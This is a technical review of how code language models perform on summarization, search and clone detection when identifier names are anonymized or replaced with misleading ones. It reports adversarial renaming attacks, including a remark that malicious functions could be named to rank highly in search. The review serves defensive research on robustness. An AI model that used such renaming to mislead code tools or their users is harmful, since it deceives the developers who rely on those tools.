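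The placeholders with types did no better than random strings on most tasks, even though they preserve more information. In method naming they were only slightly ahead, with an F1 of 38.9 compared with 38.6. code2vec may be poor at using the extra information. It has a separate vector for each placeholder and doesn't treat `local_int_1` and `local_int_2` as related.

Some of these differences could be noise. Compton and colleagues trained one network for each scheme, whereas Hooker and colleagues trained five for each condition because two training runs never give quite the same network. The improvements of 0.01 or 0.02 are therefore weak evidence. The gain of 0.059 for algorithms is more convincing, but that dataset has only 182 files. Its very small p-value comes from repeatedly splitting the same files, so it is little evidence that the result would carry over to new ones.

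Training on random strings also made the network largely insensitive to the names in test code. Its F1 was 38.4 when Compton and colleagues left the original names in and 38.6 when they hid them. But these scores are averages over ordinary names, and an attacker would look for exceptions. A variable called `contains` could still be given the vector that the network learned for the method `contains`. To guarantee that renaming has no effect, a developer has to replace the names at test time as well.

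## Code summarization without informative names

Most of what a summary of `count_outliers` should contain is visible in the code. The function counts the numbers whose absolute value exceeds a limit, and a model can infer this just as well when the names are `func0` and `var0`. It can't infer that the numbers are readings, because only the original names indicate that. How much anonymization degrades summaries therefore depends on how much of a program's purpose is expressed only in its names, which varies a lot.

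### Everyday classes and contest solutions

In 2025, Le and colleagues measured how much code summaries worsen without informative names, using two benchmarks. ClassEval contains Python classes that resemble everyday software, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-contest problems. Four language models summarized the code with its original names and again with the names hidden. The summary scores run from 0 to 100.

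| Code to summarize | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, whole classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| ClassEval, single methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

One ClassEval program implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognized the game and described how a player wins when the code had its original names, but without them it described updates to a grid, line by line, and never mentioned a game. That description could be accurate and still leave out what a reader would most want to know. The four models' scores were within 1.5 points of each other on classes with good names and 18 points apart on classes without them.

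Le and colleagues give two reasons why the contest solutions suffered so little. Their names contain little information to begin with: the median variable name is about two characters long, compared with about eight in ClassEval. Contest solutions also tend to use algorithms that a model can recognize from their structure. One example is a function called `makeSmallestPalindrome`, which looks like this with numbered placeholders:

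```python
def FUN1(VAR1: str) -> str:
    VAR1 = list(VAR1)
    VAR2 = len(VAR1)
    for VAR3 in range(VAR2):
        VAR4 = min(VAR1[VAR3], VAR1[VAR2 - 1 - VAR3])
        VAR1[VAR3] = VAR4
        VAR1[VAR2 - 1 - VAR3] = VAR4
    return "".join(VAR1)
```

Each pass through the loop compares a character with its mirror image and replaces both with whichever comes first in the alphabet. The result has to read the same in both directions, so a summary can mention palindromes even when the names are uninformative. A study of algorithm recognition, *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), fits this explanation. Random names lowered the models' recall by only 4 to 5 percentage points, and precision went up, possibly because the models no longer mistook a method called `sort` for a particular sorting algorithm.

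The contrast between the benchmarks is much weaker for single functions. Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3 lost about as much on LiveCodeBench as on ClassEval's methods. Much of the difference comes from summaries of whole classes, where the model has to infer what a group of methods is for.

GPT-4o, a language model, also scored the summaries by comparing each with a reference summary and rating it from 1 (irrelevant or wrong) to 5 (equivalent in meaning). Le and colleagues then converted the ratings to the 0–100 scale. A language model can give full marks to a correct summary that is worded differently from the reference, but it is less clear how far its ratings can be trusted. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a literature review, cites several comparisons in which language models and people largely agreed, including one on summaries of classes. But in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge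 for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) compared five models with nine human judges on about 1,200 summaries and found that even the best model often misjudged quality.

GPT-4o may also rate its own summaries too highly, but that can't explain the main result, since its own scores fell the most. A more important limitation is that the references describe the purpose of the original program. A summary that accurately describes what the anonymized code does will score badly if it misses that purpose, so a drop of 29 points doesn't mean that 29% more of the summaries were wrong.

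### Placeholders compared with misleading names

Hiding names is milder than what an attacker would do. Shen and colleagues' evaluation, which they call Face/Off, compares four naming conditions:

- the original names
- similar names, which they chose with the help of CodeBERT's vectors
- placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`
- misleading names from another function, which they assigned by kind and order of appearance, so that a function name replaces a function name and the first parameter's name replaces the first parameter's name

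They applied these to 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source functions with the descriptions their programmers wrote. Each model had to describe a function in one sentence. The study dates from September 2026, but its models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results are best read as a record of how older models performed.

The score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two sentences share. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both sentences in the same order, not necessarily next to each other. If that series has $\ell$ words, the model's sentence $n$ and the reference $m$, then precision is $\ell/n$, recall is $\ell/m$, and

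$$F_1=\frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

Suppose the reference summary is "Count the readings above a limit". The summary "Count the values above a threshold" shares four of its six words and scores 8/12, or 67%. The summary "Count the readings below a limit" is wrong, but it shares five words and scores 83%.

These are the average ROUGE-L scores in the four conditions. The first four models received instructions and two examples, while Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the other four, that is, trained them further on this task.

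| Model | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.92 | 17.34 | 15.94 | 14.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.75 | 14.08 | 14.97 | 12.76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.82 | 15.48 | 15.28 | 13.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.81 | 15.33 | 14.44 | 13.73 |
| CodeT5 | 22.64 | 16.98 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 22.22 | 15.88 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 20.06 | 15.87 | 12.98 | 9.66 |
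| CodeBERT | 19.50 | 13.24 | 13.75 | 9.84 |

Misleading names did the most damage to every model. Placeholders cost the four large models 14% to 20% of their original scores and the four small ones 26% to 39%. The small models had learned from thousands of functions with good names, and probably learned to rely on them. GraphCodeBERT receives information about data flow, which might be expected to make up for missing names, yet it lost more than CodeBERT here. (In code search it lost less.)

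In another experiment, Shen and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen name per function. The average score was 16.78 when they replaced the function's own name, 18.49 for a parameter and 19.03 for a local variable. Function names had the largest effect even though they appear only 1.1 times per snippet on average, compared with 3.3 times for parameters. An anonymizer that left function names alone would therefore preserve much of the accuracy, but an attacker could still change the name that affects the score most.

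**External names** matter too. Shen and colleagues measured their effect with the aliases mentioned earlier. Each alias moves the original name out of the code that uses it and into an added line, which could itself confuse a model, so they also tested anonymized code with a similar block of useless code and no further renaming. The relevant comparison is between the last two columns:

| Model | Placeholders | Placeholders and useless code | External names moved as well |
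|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 14.97 | 13.29 | 12.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.28 | 14.47 | 13.73 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.94 | 14.16 | 13.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.44 | 13.68 | 13.47 |

Moving the external names lowered the score by 0.21 to 0.74 points, less than adding the useless code did. Without the control, most of the drop from the added code would have looked like an effect of the names. The experiment probably understates the value of external names, since each one still appears once, in the added line.

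### Asking the model to ignore the names

Shen and colleagues tested whether asking for anonymization in the prompt would give large models its benefit. In one prompt, they warned the model that the names might have been changed and told it to replace them with neutral ones before answering, with an example of how to do so. In another, they gave examples of renamed functions with correct summaries. They also combined the two.

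The prompts hardly affected summaries of code with its original names, and they improved several of the scores for code with misleading names. But for GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, even the best prompt left the score below what the same model achieves when a separate program anonymizes the code first. With prompting alone, the misleading names stay in the model's input and can still influence the answer. The proof that renaming can't change the prediction also doesn't apply, because the model receives two renamed versions of the same code as different texts.

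### Retraining and the break-even point

Shen and colleagues also varied the training data for three of the small models, fine-tuning each on original code, anonymized code, or an equal mixture of the two.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | original code | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| | anonymized code | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
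| | mixture | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
| CodeT5 | original code | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| | anonymized code | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| | mixture | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | original code | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| | anonymized code | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| | mixture | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

As with code2vec, the table lets us separate information loss from distribution shift. For CodeT5, placeholders lower the score by 5.89 points. Fine-tuning on anonymized code recovers the 2.49 points due to distribution shift, and the remaining 3.40 are information loss. That loss is 15% of the original score for CodeT5, 19% for CodeBERT and 20% for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, compared with about 10% for code2vec. It is larger for these three models partly because a summarizer normally sees the function's name, which code2vec has to predict. Their figures may also be somewhat too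 high, because the models were pretrained on large amounts of ordinary code, and retraining them from scratch on anonymized code might recover more.

CodeT5 fine-tuned on anonymized code still scores only 14.95 on code with misleading names. It scores 19.24 regardless of the names only if an anonymizer processes the code first.

As with code2vec, whether that is worthwhile depends on how many inputs have misleading names. The following calculation uses the figures in the table and isn't one that Shen and colleagues make. If a share $p$ of the inputs is misleadingly named and the rest have their original names, ordinary CodeT5 scores $22.64-10.95p$ on average. This equals the score of the anonymized model when

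$$22.64-10.95p=19.24\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{3.40}{10.95}\approx 0.31$$

Anonymizing everything therefore helps on average only if more than about 31% of the inputs have misleading names. The same calculation gives 38% for CodeBERT and 44% for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

Few code collections are likely to contain that many misleading names by accident. But an attacker could do more harm than the table suggests, because Shen and colleagues took their misleading names from random functions and didn't search for the worst ones. If an attack reduced CodeT5's score to zero, the worst possible, the break-even share would fall to 15%, its minimum on these figures. Averages also matter less to someone who needs a guarantee for each input, such as an analyst summarizing suspected malware.

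CodeT5 fine-tuned on a mixture of code with original names and code with placeholders scores 22.68 on the former and 19.28 on the latter, matching the model specialized for each. A developer could therefore use the same model for everything and run the anonymizer only on code from untrusted sources. Without the anonymizer, training on the mixture gives almost no protection against misleading names, on which the model scores 12.34.

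### Scores that reward copying

All of these figures rely on ROUGE-L as a measure of summary quality. A programmer who writes a function called `get_vid_from_url` will probably use the words "from" and "URL" in its description. A model can then score well by copying words from the name, and anonymization will appear to make summaries worse because it removes those words.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, found that this happens a lot. They used Python functions from CodeXGLUE and measured BLEU-4, which scores a summary by how many of its sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference. Summaries tended to score higher the more words the reference shared with the code. They then changed only the function's name, or removed everything except the function's first line:

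| Code the model receives | CodeT5 | CodeT5, fine-tuned on code changed in this way | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.66 | 17.66 | 22.41 |
| Function name scrambled | 11.59 | 14.80 | 21.25 |
| Another function's name | 11.34 | 13.12 | 21.23 |
| First line only | 13.94 | 15.27 | 18.16 |

CodeT5 summarized functions better from the first line alone than from the whole function with its name scrambled, even when fine-tuned for each case. The name apparently helped it more than the entire body did. Llama 2 depended much less on the name and more on the body.

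Shen and colleagues reply to this objection that the exact function name occurs in only 2 of their 600 reference descriptions. This is a weak answer, because a summary can take "URL" from `get_vid_from_url` without containing the whole name. One of their experiments suggests that shared words matter a great deal. When they put all the words and symbols of each function in random order, which destroys the program, GPT-3.5-turbo still scored 15.04, slightly above the 14.97 it scored with the code intact and placeholders for names.

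Similar names lowered the scores of GPT-3.5-turbo and CodeBERT slightly more than placeholders did. This is also suspicious, because a near-synonym should do almost as well as the original if a model needs only the name's meaning. Some of the substitutes may have been bad, but losing word matches with the reference summaries would also lower the scores.

Another of Shen and colleagues' tests avoids the problem by giving the model a function and having it choose between the correct description and that of the function that supplied the misleading names. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.98% of the time with both the original names and placeholders, and 76.11% of the time with misleading names. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 showed the same pattern. The test is easy, since the two descriptions usually have nothing to do with each other, but it indicates that these models could still identify the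 code's general purpose when names were replaced with placeholders. ROUGE-L therefore probably exaggerates the harm from placeholders, and the break-even shares above are probably too high.

Copying can't account for everything, however. Le and colleagues' judge compared meanings, and the scores for classes still fell by 11 to 29 points.

### Purposes that the code doesn't contain

Some of that loss is unavoidable. *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a C function called `rtp_sess_ssrc`. It takes an address and returns the number stored four bytes after it, or zero if the address is zero. The paper's model described the function as getting the source for an RTP/RTCP socket, a kind of network connection used for audio and video. That is correct, but countless functions read a number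 from an address this way, so without the name nobody could tell that this one has anything to do with networks.

The example comes from work on compiled programs, where names are normally missing rather than removed as a defense. A compiler discards most names, and a decompiler, which turns the machine code back into something like C, has to make up replacements such as `param_1`. Function names may survive in a separate table, but stripping the program deletes that table. Al-Kaswan and colleagues collected about 215,000 decompiled C functions with descriptions and fine-tuned CodeT5 on them to produce BinT5. They fine-tuned and tested it separately on each version of the code, so the drops from the second row to the third and fourth mostly reflect lost information.

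| Version of the code | BLEU-4 | BLEU-4 without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Original C | 60.83 | 45.86 |
| Decompiled, function names intact | 58.82 | 42.48 |
| Decompiled, function's own name removed | 46.99 | – |
| Decompiled, all names replaced with placeholders | 44.21 | 25.38 |
| Stripped before decompiling | 11.26 | 7.19 |

Decompiling alone lowered the score by just two points, even though it removed the names of local variables and parameters. Removing the function's own name lowered it by another 12, and replacing all the remaining names by only about 3 more. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that the function's name is the most valuable one. Missing names alone can't explain the very low scores for stripped programs, because the decompiler often failed to find where a stripped function begins and ends, and the dataset had only about 14,000 such functions.

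Placeholders lowered the score by 25% when duplicates were included and by 40% when they were excluded. Many C programs include copies of the same libraries, so a model can remember a function's purpose from training even if it couldn't have inferred it. Such memory might also explain a result in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022), in which models accurately described code that people could no longer understand because its class and function names were hidden.

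BLEU is no more reliable here than ROUGE-L. For one function, the reference was "Toggle usage of SIMD instructions" and BinT5 wrote "Enable or Disable the Simd Channel", which is close in meaning but scored zero. Al-Kaswan and colleagues looked at 25 low-scoring summaries and found that about 11 were similar in meaning to the reference.

Later systems for compiled programs give the model more than the decompiled text. *BinXSight* (Liu et al., 2026) describes one that adds a graph of the possible paths through the function and another that combines machine code and decompiled code in a single graph. General-purpose language models can also help. *REFORGE* (2026) reports that GPT models tested on compiled programs in 2023 wrote useful descriptions but were poor at recovering the original names.

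Removing informative names does much less harm on tasks that don't require knowing the code's purpose. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 correctly translated 92.9% of functions into Python from the original code and 90.0% after five kinds of obfuscation, two of which replaced the names. A translator has to preserve only what the code does, which the obfuscation leaves unchanged.

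### A test on a 2026 model

There seem to be no published summarization tests of the strongest models of late 2026. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) comes closest, with a small case study of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier that year. The study used a JavaScript program that arranges the points of a network by simulating forces between them. Guzmán Lorenzo gave some variables the opposite of their proper names, so that `repulsion` became `attraction`, and then obfuscated the program by encoding its strings and scrambling its control flow.

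When Opus 4.6 had to turn obfuscated code back into readable code, it kept wrong names in every standard run, and telling it to check each name against the mathematics made no difference. But in 15 of the 17 runs whose comments Guzmán Lorenzo scored, the model correctly described the real operation in a comment next to a variable with the wrong name. When the code hadn't been obfuscated, it corrected the wrong names.

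This suggests that misleading names harm a newer model's descriptions much less than they harmed those of GPT-3.5-turbo or CodeT5. The evidence is weak, because the same person designed the test and scored the comments, and knew which names were wrong. The program also implements a well-known algorithm, so its formulas reveal its purpose, much like the loop that builds a palindrome. A class like the Minesweeper game, whose purpose is harder to see without its names, would be a more demanding test.

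## Code search and clone detection without informative names

A search for "count the readings above a limit" should find `count_outliers`, and the words `count`, `readings` and `limit` in the code make that easy. After placeholders replace them, the function behaves the same but shares no words with the query. Clone detection should suffer much less than search because it compares two pieces of code, rather than code with an English query, and both pieces keep their loops and comparisons after anonymization.

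Most of the search models below are embedding models. They turn the query and each function into vectors, then rank the functions by how close their vectors are to the query's.

### Removing one kind of name at a time

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, made 16 renamed versions of standard datasets and fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT on each. They replaced the names of variables, the names in function definitions, the names in function calls, or all three. The new names were either random strings such as `oe4yqk4cit2maq7t` or real names shuffled around, so that `bubble_sort` might become `aes_encryption`. These are the results for random strings, with MRR multiplied by 100:

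| Names replaced | Java search, MRR | Python search, MRR | Java clone detection, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.36 | 68.17 | 94.87 |
| Variables | 67.73 | 59.80 | 92.64 |
| Function definitions | 60.89 | 55.43 | 93.97 |
| Function calls | 69.84 | 65.61 | 94.72 |
| All three | 17.42 | 24.09 | 86.77 |

For Java search, the three separate losses add up to less than 13 points, but removing all the names at once causes a loss of 53, probably because names duplicate each other. In `count_outliers`, the word "count" is both in the function's name and in a variable, so removing either one leaves the other.

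Suppose a model can find the right result from the function name alone for 70 queries out of 100 and from the variable names alone for 60, and that 45 queries are in both groups. With all the names, it finds 70 + 60 − 45 = 85 results. It loses 15 of them if only the variable names are removed and 25 if only the function names are. Removing both loses all 85, although the separate losses suggest that names account for 40 at most. An experiment that removes one kind of name at a time measures only the results that the remaining names can't recover, so it misses the 45 that either kind is enough to find.

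This matters for anyone who wants to anonymize only some names. Call names seem to contribute almost nothing in the table (half a point for Java), but they may contribute a lot once the other names are gone. It is also unclear whether the call names include those of library functions, which a defense could keep. In the published example `std::swap` keeps its name, but an earlier version of the study, *Which Features Are Learned by CodeBERT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023), describes `swap` as becoming `fun2`.

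The 2023 study almost certainly retrained its model rather than only testing an existing one on renamed code. Its abstract mentions "well-trained models (CodeBERT)", which suggests otherwise, but its method section describes training GraphCodeBERT separately for each dataset, on a random 80% of the examples, and testing it on the rest. Zhang, Cao and colleagues also describe retraining and give nearly identical numbers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues write that they used the test portion of the data from *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020), but their 175,878 Java examples are exactly its training and test sets combined. With retraining, the drops should come mostly from information loss, and partly from distribution shift, because the model had been pre-trained on ordinary code.

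The scores for original names are less certain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the GraphCodeBERT paper, but in that paper Guo and colleagues report different ones: 69.1 for Java and 69.2 for Python when the network searches the whole collection, and 75.7 and 87.9 when it chooses among 1,000 functions. The 2023 study describes the second setup. If 75.7 is the right baseline for Java, the separate losses add up to 29 points and the joint loss is 58, which still supports the argument about duplicated names. The Python results don't support it if the baseline is 87.9.

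### Better evidence that names duplicate each other

Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie (2025), in *SACL*, ran a cleaner test that measured every condition the same way. They tested existing embedding models, without retraining them, on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They first removed the comments and docstrings from the code, then replaced names with placeholders such as `func_0` and `var_0`. The table gives the right function's average rank, where 1 is perfect.

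| Names replaced | GIST-large, all code anonymized | GIST-large, only the right answer anonymized | OpenAI small model, all code anonymized | OpenAI small model, only the right answer anonymized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Variables | 1.35 | 5.18 | 2.23 | 22.48 |
| Functions | 8.05 | 20.29 | 1.74 | 1.95 |
| Both | 87.18 | 288.27 | 25.92 | 96.98 |

With the OpenAI model, the right function ranks around second on average if either kind of name is kept, and about 26th if both are removed. The absolute numbers probably exaggerate how much names matter in practice, because HumanEval's queries contain the function's signature, including its name. A few very bad results can also dominate an average rank.

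The columns where only the right answer is anonymized show that anonymizing part of a collection harms search. If a developer anonymized only code from untrusted sources, which is reasonable for summarization, that code would fall far down the search results, so a search engine has to anonymize its whole collection or none of it.

Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie also found a way to recover part of the loss. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, describe each anonymized function in English, and then combined two similarity scores:

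$$\text{score} = 0.3\cdot\text{similarity to the code} + 0.7\cdot\text{similarity to the description}$$

One query asks for a string of numbers separated by spaces. Using code alone, the right function scored 0.486, below an unrelated function at 0.540. The right function's description, which mentions "space-separated integers", scored 0.726. Combining the code and description scores gave the right function 0.654 and the unrelated one 0.554, which moved the right function to the top. Across all of HumanEval, combining the scores raised the share of queries with the right function in first place from 18.9% to 31.7%.

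The language model's descriptions don't weaken the guarantee against renaming, provided the model is given only canonicalized code. They can't recover a purpose that was expressed only in the names, but they put the remaining information into the same language as the query.

### Why clone detection loses less

In the 2023 study, removing all three kinds of names lowered the F1 for clone detection by only 8 points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say search differs because a search model has to connect English with code, and most of the English in code is in its names. A clone detector can compare code directly with other code, such as one loop with another. People who copy code also often rename things, so a good detector shouldn't rely on names anyway.

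How much names can help depends on the kind of clone. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, use the standard classification:

- Type 1: the pieces differ only in comments, spacing and layout.
- Type 2: they also differ in identifiers, types or literal values.
- Type 3: someone has also added, removed or changed statements.
- Type 4: the code looks different but does the same job.

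After canonicalization, a plain text comparison finds clones that differ only by a consistent renaming. Names remain useful for finding Type 4 clones, which do the same thing with different code. Two functions called `downloadPage` probably do similar things even if one uses a loop and the other a library call.

The 8-point loss also made the gap between the detector's F1 and a perfect score about 2.6 times as large, increasing it from 5.13 to 13.23 points.

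The test is also fairly easy. Its dataset, BigCloneBench, covers only ten functionalities, and its 1.3 million pairs come from about 9,000 pieces of code. Each piece appears in nearly 300 pairs on average, so a random split of the pairs puts almost every piece in both the training and the test data. The network can learn which of the ten functionalities each piece implements, which wouldn't help with unfamiliar code.

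*MediaWiki Code2Code Search* (2026) reports a similar result from a small test in which the queries were code rather than English. On queries with obfuscated names, a neural search model scored 0.83, compared with 0.53 for BM25, a standard word-matching method. (The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results are nearer the top of the first ten.) On ordinary queries, the scores were much closer, at 0.90 and 0.82. The test had only 27 queries across four categories, so the exact values mean little.

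For a clone detector under attack, anonymization looks like a good bargain. The ALERT attack, which renames only variables, reversed 28% of CodeBERT's correct answers on clones, while replacing variable names cost GraphCodeBERT only about 2 points of F1. If the cost is similar for CodeBERT, anonymizing its input would pay off once roughly one input in ten is an attack. (This mixes F1 with accuracy, so it is only a rough estimate.)

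Clone detectors are also vulnerable to changes other than renaming. Xu and colleagues tested 14 detectors against 51 rewrites that preserve behavior, such as turning `5` into `(2+3)` or `a < b` into `b > a`. Renaming is one of the 51, and the only one that anonymization would undo. Of 25 combinations of detector and dataset with an F1 above 90%, 21 lost at least 10 points when the researchers applied all the rewrites together.

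### The CLARC benchmark

The most detailed measurements for search come from CLARC, which Wang, Huang and colleagues published in March 2026. It has 1,245 pairs of an English query and a C or C++ function for testing, from 45 popular GitHub projects, and another 5,472 pairs for training, from 99 other projects. All the functions compile. The researchers sorted them by what they depend on:

- 526 functions use only the standard library.
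- 469 also use types that the project defines.
- 250 call other functions in the project, called helper functions.

Language models wrote the queries, with instructions to describe what the function does and leave out function and variable names. Experienced engineers also wrote descriptions for 125 functions in each group, and three doctoral students compared the two sets without knowing which was which. The students rated the models' descriptions at least as highly as the engineers'. Searches using the engineers' queries gave similar results.

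The table gives the MRR with original names, with neutral placeholders such as `func_a` and `var_b`, and with random strings. For the last group, the researchers put each function and its helpers into one piece of text.

| Functions | Model | Original names | Neutral placeholders | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard library only | CodeT5+ | 58.84 | 40.18 | 29.52 |
| | Nomic-emb-code | 86.23 | 84.03 | 72.78 |
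| | OASIS | 86.54 | 83.66 | 78.74 |
| | OpenAI's large embedding model | 80.16 | 70.13 | 60.75 |
| | Voyage-code-3 | 86.93 | 84.22 | 80.68 |
| Custom types | CodeT5+ | 46.67 | 15.67 | 11.27 |
| | Nomic-emb-code | 91.61 | 67.65 | 48.23 |
| | OASIS | 88.30 | 68.91 | 60.19 |
| | OpenAI's large embedding model | 81.66 | 37.14 | 27.55 |
| | Voyage-code-3 | 92.10 | 77.18 | 69.43 |
| Helper functions | CodeT5+ | 17.78 | 5.21 | 5.18 |
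| | Nomic-emb-code | 64.93 | 34.22 | 26.06 |
| | OASIS | 63.53 | 36.08 | 30.51 |
| | OpenAI's large embedding model | 78.76 | 29.44 | 28.64 |
| | Voyage-code-3 | 85.43 | 58.58 | 61.15 |

For functions that use only the standard library, neutral placeholders lowered the three best models' scores by just 2 to 3 points. This result is very different from the 2023 study's, probably in large part because of the queries. The 2023 study used CodeSearchNet, where each query is the function's own documentation. *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (2019) warns that the same person often writes the code and the documentation at the same time, and so uses the same words in both. CLARC's queries avoid most of this overlap. On the original code, BM25 had an MRR of only 8.20 for the standard-library group.

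The drop is much larger for custom types. Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that models rely on the names of types to understand them. This is plausible, but the queries also contribute to the drop. For this group, the language model was instructed to state the types of the inputs and outputs, and the published sample query mentions a structure called `OptAnc` with two integers, "left" and "right". Anonymization removes `OptAnc` from the code but not from the query. A programmer who remembers a type's name would have the same problem, but one who doesn't would see a smaller drop than the table suggests.

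Another 2026 benchmark, *Scientific Code Search at Scale*, masks identifiers for precisely this reason, so that a system can't score well by matching keywords.

The researchers also compiled the functions to assembly language, which removes names altogether. In the standard-library group, MRR fell to 29.02 for Voyage-code-3 and 8.61 for OpenAI's model. Missing names can't be the main cause, since Voyage-code-3 scored 84.22 with placeholders. Compilation also made the average function in this group about six times longer and put it in a language that these models handle poorly.

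### Neutral placeholders and random strings

Neutral placeholders beat random strings in nearly every comparison. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that the prefixes help, since `func_a` is recognizably a function. But a reader can usually tell that from the syntax, so the prefixes may not explain Nomic-emb-code's 19-point gap on custom types. Models also split random strings into many meaningless pieces, which lengthens the input and makes repeated names harder to match. The benchmark doesn't test these explanations separately.

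The clearest exception is Voyage-code-3 on functions with helpers. It did better with random strings than with placeholders, by 2.6 points when the helpers were in the same text and by 3.9 when they were separate. The random scores are averages over ten draws with standard errors below 1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to the particular strings drawn. Placeholders may have done worse because every anonymized function in the collection contains the same `func_a` and `var_b`, which could make long pieces of code look more alike to this model, but nobody seems to have tested this. In a few other comparisons for this group, the two schemes scored almost the same.

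The researchers also measured how far a function's vector moves when its names change. The vector tended to move further when they replaced a larger share of the text, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.76. The function's length and the complexity of its control flow made little difference. A larger movement doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking, because the vectors of all the other functions move too.

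### Fine-tuning on placeholders

All the scores in the last table come from models that CLARC's creators hadn't trained further, so the drops mix information loss with distribution shift. Their fine-tuning experiment allows a separation for CodeT5+, using the same subtraction as for code2vec. These are the MRR values for neutral placeholders:

| | Standard library only | Custom types | Helper functions |
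|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and tested on original names | 76.51 | 67.00 | 41.91 |
| Fine-tuned on original names, tested on placeholders | 70.19 | 31.93 | 14.97 |
| Fine-tuned and tested on placeholders | 72.69 | 38.66 | 20.44 |
| Information loss | 3.82 | 28.34 | 21.47 |
| Distribution shift | 2.50 | 6.73 | 5.47 |

The baseline has to be the model fine-tuned on original names, because fine-tuning on C and C++ itself improves search. Fine-tuning on code with its original names raised CodeT5+'s score on anonymized code from 40.18 to 70.19, even though that training included no placeholders. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 58.84 on the standard-library group, and using that score as the baseline would make removing names appear to improve search by 14 points.

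For custom types and helper functions, about four fifths of the drop comes from lost information, compared with about half for code2vec. Part of this loss occurs because the queries still contain type names, which a model cannot match to placeholders however much it is trained on anonymized code.

The figures for random strings show why the term "information loss" shouldn't be taken too literally. For the standard-library group, the same calculation gives a loss of 15.58 points with random strings, four times the loss with neutral placeholders. But random strings show just as clearly which names are the same, and compared with placeholders they hide only the kind of entity, which is mostly obvious anyway. Most of the extra loss must therefore be information that is still in the code but that the network didn't learn to use. It trained on only 5,472 examples, five times each.

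Fine-tuning on placeholders did not help OASIS, an embedding model whose training already included steps to make it more robust. Its score on anonymized functions with custom types fell from 68.91 to 53.25. It gained about a point on those with helpers and lost slightly on those that use only the standard library. Fine-tuning on original names lowered its scores in all three groups. The small training set apparently damaged the model's existing abilities, so these results don't measure how much of its original drop came from distribution shift. A developer with a strong search model and little data may do better to anonymize code before passing it to the model, without fine-tuning.

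### Misleading names in search results

Shen and colleagues tested search on the same 600 functions and naming conditions that they used for summaries. They fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on ordinary code and used OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 as it was. These are the MRR scores:

| Model | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.05 | 84.19 | 72.77 | 37.06 |
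| GraphCodeBERT | 93.98 | 86.78 | 79.81 | 45.82 |
| Text-embedding-3 | 91.48 | 78.13 | 72.15 | 47.21 |

Placeholders lower scores by 14 to 20 points, and misleading names lower them by 44 to 56. In a search engine, a misleading name can push a function down for queries it should match and up for queries it shouldn't. Someone who wants programmers to copy a malicious function could give it names that people are likely to search for.

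GraphCodeBERT's score dropped about 6 points less than CodeBERT's when placeholders replaced identifier names. This is some evidence that the data flow GraphCodeBERT receives can substitute for names in code search, but the comparison involves only one trained model of each kind.

Its 79.81 with placeholders is also far above the 17.42 for Java in the 2023 study, even though Shen and colleagues hadn't retrained it on anonymized code. Their collection is smaller, which makes every search easier, and they left external names in place. When a function's other names are all gone, a call such as `json.loads` may be the only English left for a query to match.

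Misleading names did much less damage when the model had trained on them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained GraphCodeBERT on shuffled names, and its MRR for Java was 17.03 with all names shuffled, almost the same as the 17.42 with random strings. The MRR of 25.65 in their table for Python with only the function definitions shuffled seems to contradict this, but it is probably a misprint, because Zhang, Cao and colleagues give 55.65 for the same experiment. A network trained only on unreliable names apparently learns to ignore them, but it then also loses the benefit of good names.

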